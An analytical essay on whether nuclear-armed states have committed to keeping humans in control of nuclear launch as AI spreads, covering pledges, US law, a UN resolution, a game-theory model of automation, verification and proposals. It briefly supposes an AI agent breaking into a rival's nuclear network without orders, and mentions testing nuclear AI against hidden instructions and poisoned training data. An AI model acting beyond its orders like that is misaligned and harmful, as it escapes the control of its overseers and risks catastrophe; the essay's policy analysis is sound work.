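A weaker country that fears its enemy's AI might leave its nuclear forces under human control if it trusted the enemy to do the same. Four of the five major nuclear powers have endorsed human control of nuclear decisions, the US Congress has written a version of it into law, and the UN General Assembly has demanded it of every nuclear-armed state. But according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches by itself, but still have not formally committed to renouncing one.

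### What each text covers

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. A few months earlier, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as Su and colleagues describe. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

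Congress addressed the use of AI in nuclear decisions in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Its main provision, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is that any use of AI should preserve the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons.

| Text | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
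| American posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions | None |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out "sovereign decisions" | None |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the President's decisions | A statement of policy in American law |
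| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems | None |

The word "informing" extends the two 2022 texts to at least some of the software that warns or advises a leader, which the Biden–Xi sentence and the quoted part of Section 1638 leave out.

Section 1638 is the only one of these texts with any legal status, but a statement of policy doesn't prohibit anything by itself. In 2023, some members of Congress introduced a bill that would have gone further by stopping the government from spending money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". Congress passes a new defence authorisation act every year, and could use any of them to turn the policy into a prohibition or to drop it.

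The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes furthest. It demands human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea and Israel voted against. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

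Britain and France opposed a resolution that cites their own policy of human control. Mennesson and Harjani attribute this to nuclear-armed states not wanting anyone else to regulate their weapons. I would not take it as a sign that Britain and France have abandoned the policy. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the American delegation made a similar complaint about a broader resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to a "global governance regime". The United States had supported a similar resolution a year before. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence.

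### The other five nuclear-armed states

Russia has no clear official position. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine tasks. His objection is to immature technology, so better AI could remove it. In talks on conventional weapons, Russia has also rejected the idea of setting forms and degrees of human involvement.

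India had no official position on human control of nuclear decisions when Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025. A year later its delegate, Manish Tewari, told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. Pakistan had already endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a 2024 document from a summit on responsible military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

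North Korea has made no such statement. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces allows pre-emptive use and provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law leaves open whether people or machines would carry out that strike. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it would control them.

The three countries that have not endorsed human control are therefore Russia, North Korea and Israel. Russia and North Korea are also among the states with the strongest reasons to automate.

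### Do the new US–China talks cover nuclear command?

Nothing in the published statements suggests that pledges and laws reduce the pressure. The September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The Chinese government's account of the summit included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. War on the Rocks quotes both accounts, and neither quoted passage mentions nuclear command. On 6 November the article still described the next exchange as upcoming.

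The incident channel could still be useful in a nuclear crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese nuclear network without orders, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the intrusion, though Beijing might not believe it.

Experts from the two countries have proposed more specific measures. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, The Straits Times reports.

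### What "in the loop" leaves open

Suppose AI software combines satellite and radar data and reports that 200 missiles are on their way. A second program recommends a single response. The President has 90 seconds and can't check either program's output. He presses a button marked "confirm", and missile crews turn their keys.

This satisfies the Biden–Xi understanding because a human made the decision, and Section 1638 because people carried it out. The 2022 texts might cover the two programs, but each government judges for itself which actions are "critical". A government could also claim to have a human in the loop for early warning because a technician watches the screen.

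Even the automated "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed might be compatible with some of this wording, since a lawyer could argue that the President had decided by approving the responses in advance. That seems a strained reading of Section 1638, which requires human action in carrying out the decision. But somebody would have to switch the system on, and that might count as the human action, since the quoted words don't specify when it must happen.

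Su and colleagues found that states have not agreed which actions must stay in human hands. In the debate on conventional weapons, the United States avoids the word "control" and prefers "judgment". Some countries without nuclear weapons worry that insisting on a human decision to use them makes it sound acceptable for humans to do so. Because of their objections, the United States left the sentence on nuclear weapons out of its 2023 declaration on military AI.

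A more useful pledge would set conditions for the human decision. It could, for instance, bar any launch until a person has seen evidence of the attack that did not pass through the same AI system. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because nuclear-armed states have not had sustained discussions about how each would put it into practice.

### When a promise changes a government's choice

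Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to automate nuclear launch. The best outcome for both is that neither does. But each fears being at a disadvantage if it refrains and its rival automates. The table shows how one country values each outcome.

| | Rival refrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country refrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country automates** | 7 | 3 |

The country will do what its rival does if it is sure what that will be. When it is unsure, it is better off refraining from automation as long as it puts the chance that its rival will refrain above 50%. A pledge that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would therefore lead it to refrain instead of automate, even though the technology and the missiles had stayed the same.

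A rival that secretly plans to automate would make the same pledge as one that plans to refrain. Its payoff is 7 if the other side refrains and 3 if the other side automates, so it wants the other side to believe its promise. A promise is more convincing when a state would lose something by breaking it, which is a reason to prefer a treaty to a sentence in a summit statement.

Now suppose one country wants to use an automated threat to take territory, and values automating alone at 12 instead of 7. Automating gets it 12 rather than 10 if its rival refrains, and 3 rather than 0 if its rival automates, so a pledge from its rival won't change its choice. To deter it when it is sure its rival will refrain, other states would need to threaten an expected penalty of more than 2. If they had a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty itself would have to be more than 20, twice the value of mutual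 restraint.

But if the country announces the system, as it must to frighten anyone, it is almost certain to face the penalty, so a penalty of just over 2 is enough. A treaty would also hurt a country that was only bluffing, because claiming to have an automated system would mean claiming to have broken the treaty.

A government that is losing a war may value the gamble at 50 instead of 12, though, and ignore any penalty that other states could realistically impose. Breaking a treaty might even make its threat more believable, since the government would have accepted a penalty to make it.

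A government that only wants speed may sincerely prefer mutual restraint, so a trustworthy pledge could reassure it. But its rival knows that the government could automate in secret.

### What could anyone verify?

Schwartz and Horowitz think compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to verify. A government could open its launch software to inspectors and then replace it the next day.

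Hardware is somewhat easier to check because an inspector can trace a wire more easily than interpret a neural network. A launch circuit could require a switch that only a person can close, with no data line running to it, though the owner could still add a bypass after the inspector left. Su and colleagues cite the permissive action link as a precedent for building restraint into weapons. This device stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

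If a country has secretly connected 10 of its 50 launch centres to an automated system, inspectors who visit five at random have a 69% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. But if they would recognise the hidden connection at only one in five of the connected centres they visit, their chance of finding it falls to about 19%. Visiting more sites would help, but a country is unlikely to let its enemy study the wiring of every launch centre. Even ordinary nuclear arms control is faltering. New START, the treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's missile bases, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT review conference that May ended without an agreed final document.

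Without inspections, outsiders can still read a published doctrine, watch exercises, and notice an uncrewed aircraft or submarine large enough to carry a nuclear weapon. None of this proves that a human controls the launch, but a country that refuses to publish a doctrine or builds uncrewed nuclear bombers gives its rivals a reason to worry.

Perry World House is more optimistic about AI agreements than about most nuclear ones. Much military AI comes from private companies, so some of the standards for testing it are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing classified programmes. Perry World House also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. That is plausible for nuclear command systems, which rely on old equipment. But with a shared testing standard, Beijing would learn only how Washington says it tests its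 software, and the results would probably be secret.

### The proposals

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that several nuclear-armed states sign a binding treaty prohibiting automated launch, and that each signatory also write the ban into its own law. Domestic law could solve part of the verification problem in the United States, because members of Congress, unlike Chinese inspectors, can question officials about classified programmes and refuse to fund them. A law would do much less in Russia or North Korea, where a leader who wanted to automate launch could change or ignore it.

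The plan for sanctions has a similar weakness. States would announce in advance that they would punish any country that intelligence showed had built such a system. This might deter a country that trades heavily with the West, but Russia and North Korea are already under severe sanctions. Intelligence agencies would also have to be confident enough to accuse a nuclear-armed state over software they had probably never seen.

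Schwartz and Horowitz also want nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike capability, which addresses the fear behind defensive automation. This could backfire if the new weapons also looked useful for a first strike, because the rival would feel less secure. It would do little to stop a leader who wanted to automate in order to coerce a neighbour.

Kimball proposes that countries move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would reduce the demand for speed. If a country's doctrine gave its leader a day to respond, software that saved four minutes would matter little. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. But Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding more firmly to plans for launching on warning or under attack. Kimball also proposes regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear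 operations, with independent audits.

Su and colleagues focus on steps that need less trust. Governments could tell each other which features of AI systems they find most destabilising, publish national policies, and set up hotlines for incidents involving AI, including one between India and Pakistan. They also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They think no such system is operating yet, so no state would have to give one up. The ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle able to carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise call a nuclear drone conventional. But it would be much harder to get armed forces that are buying drones in large numbers to accept a ban that broad.

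A hotline is too slow when a government has only seconds to judge an incoming attack. In the 2025 war between India and Pakistan, according to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. An earlier agreement, such as a ban on putting nuclear warheads on missiles of that type, might have helped more, although Pakistan would still have had to trust India to keep it. A hotline could be useful in the hours afterwards, when both governments are deciding what to do next.

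The risk-assessment framework published by the Federation of American Scientists deals with early warning and advice, which most of the pledges leave out. Several American defence and nuclear agencies would write it together. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, would then apply it. They would run three kinds of test:

- how often a system invents false information, using realistic and possibly secret military data
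- whether operators trust it too much, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the system and its operators respond to simulated attacks, such as hidden instructions or poisoned training data

This seems the most practical of the proposals, because the United States could adopt it without persuading anyone else. It would also fill a gap, since participants at the Federation's 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or measures for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. They wanted officials to compare each proposed use of AI with other ways of getting the same benefit, such as a change of doctrine.

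But the framework does not set a failure rate that would rule a system out. Strategic Command would also be testing tools it might want to use itself. If the results stayed secret, the tests could make American systems safer without giving Beijing or Moscow any more reason to trust them.
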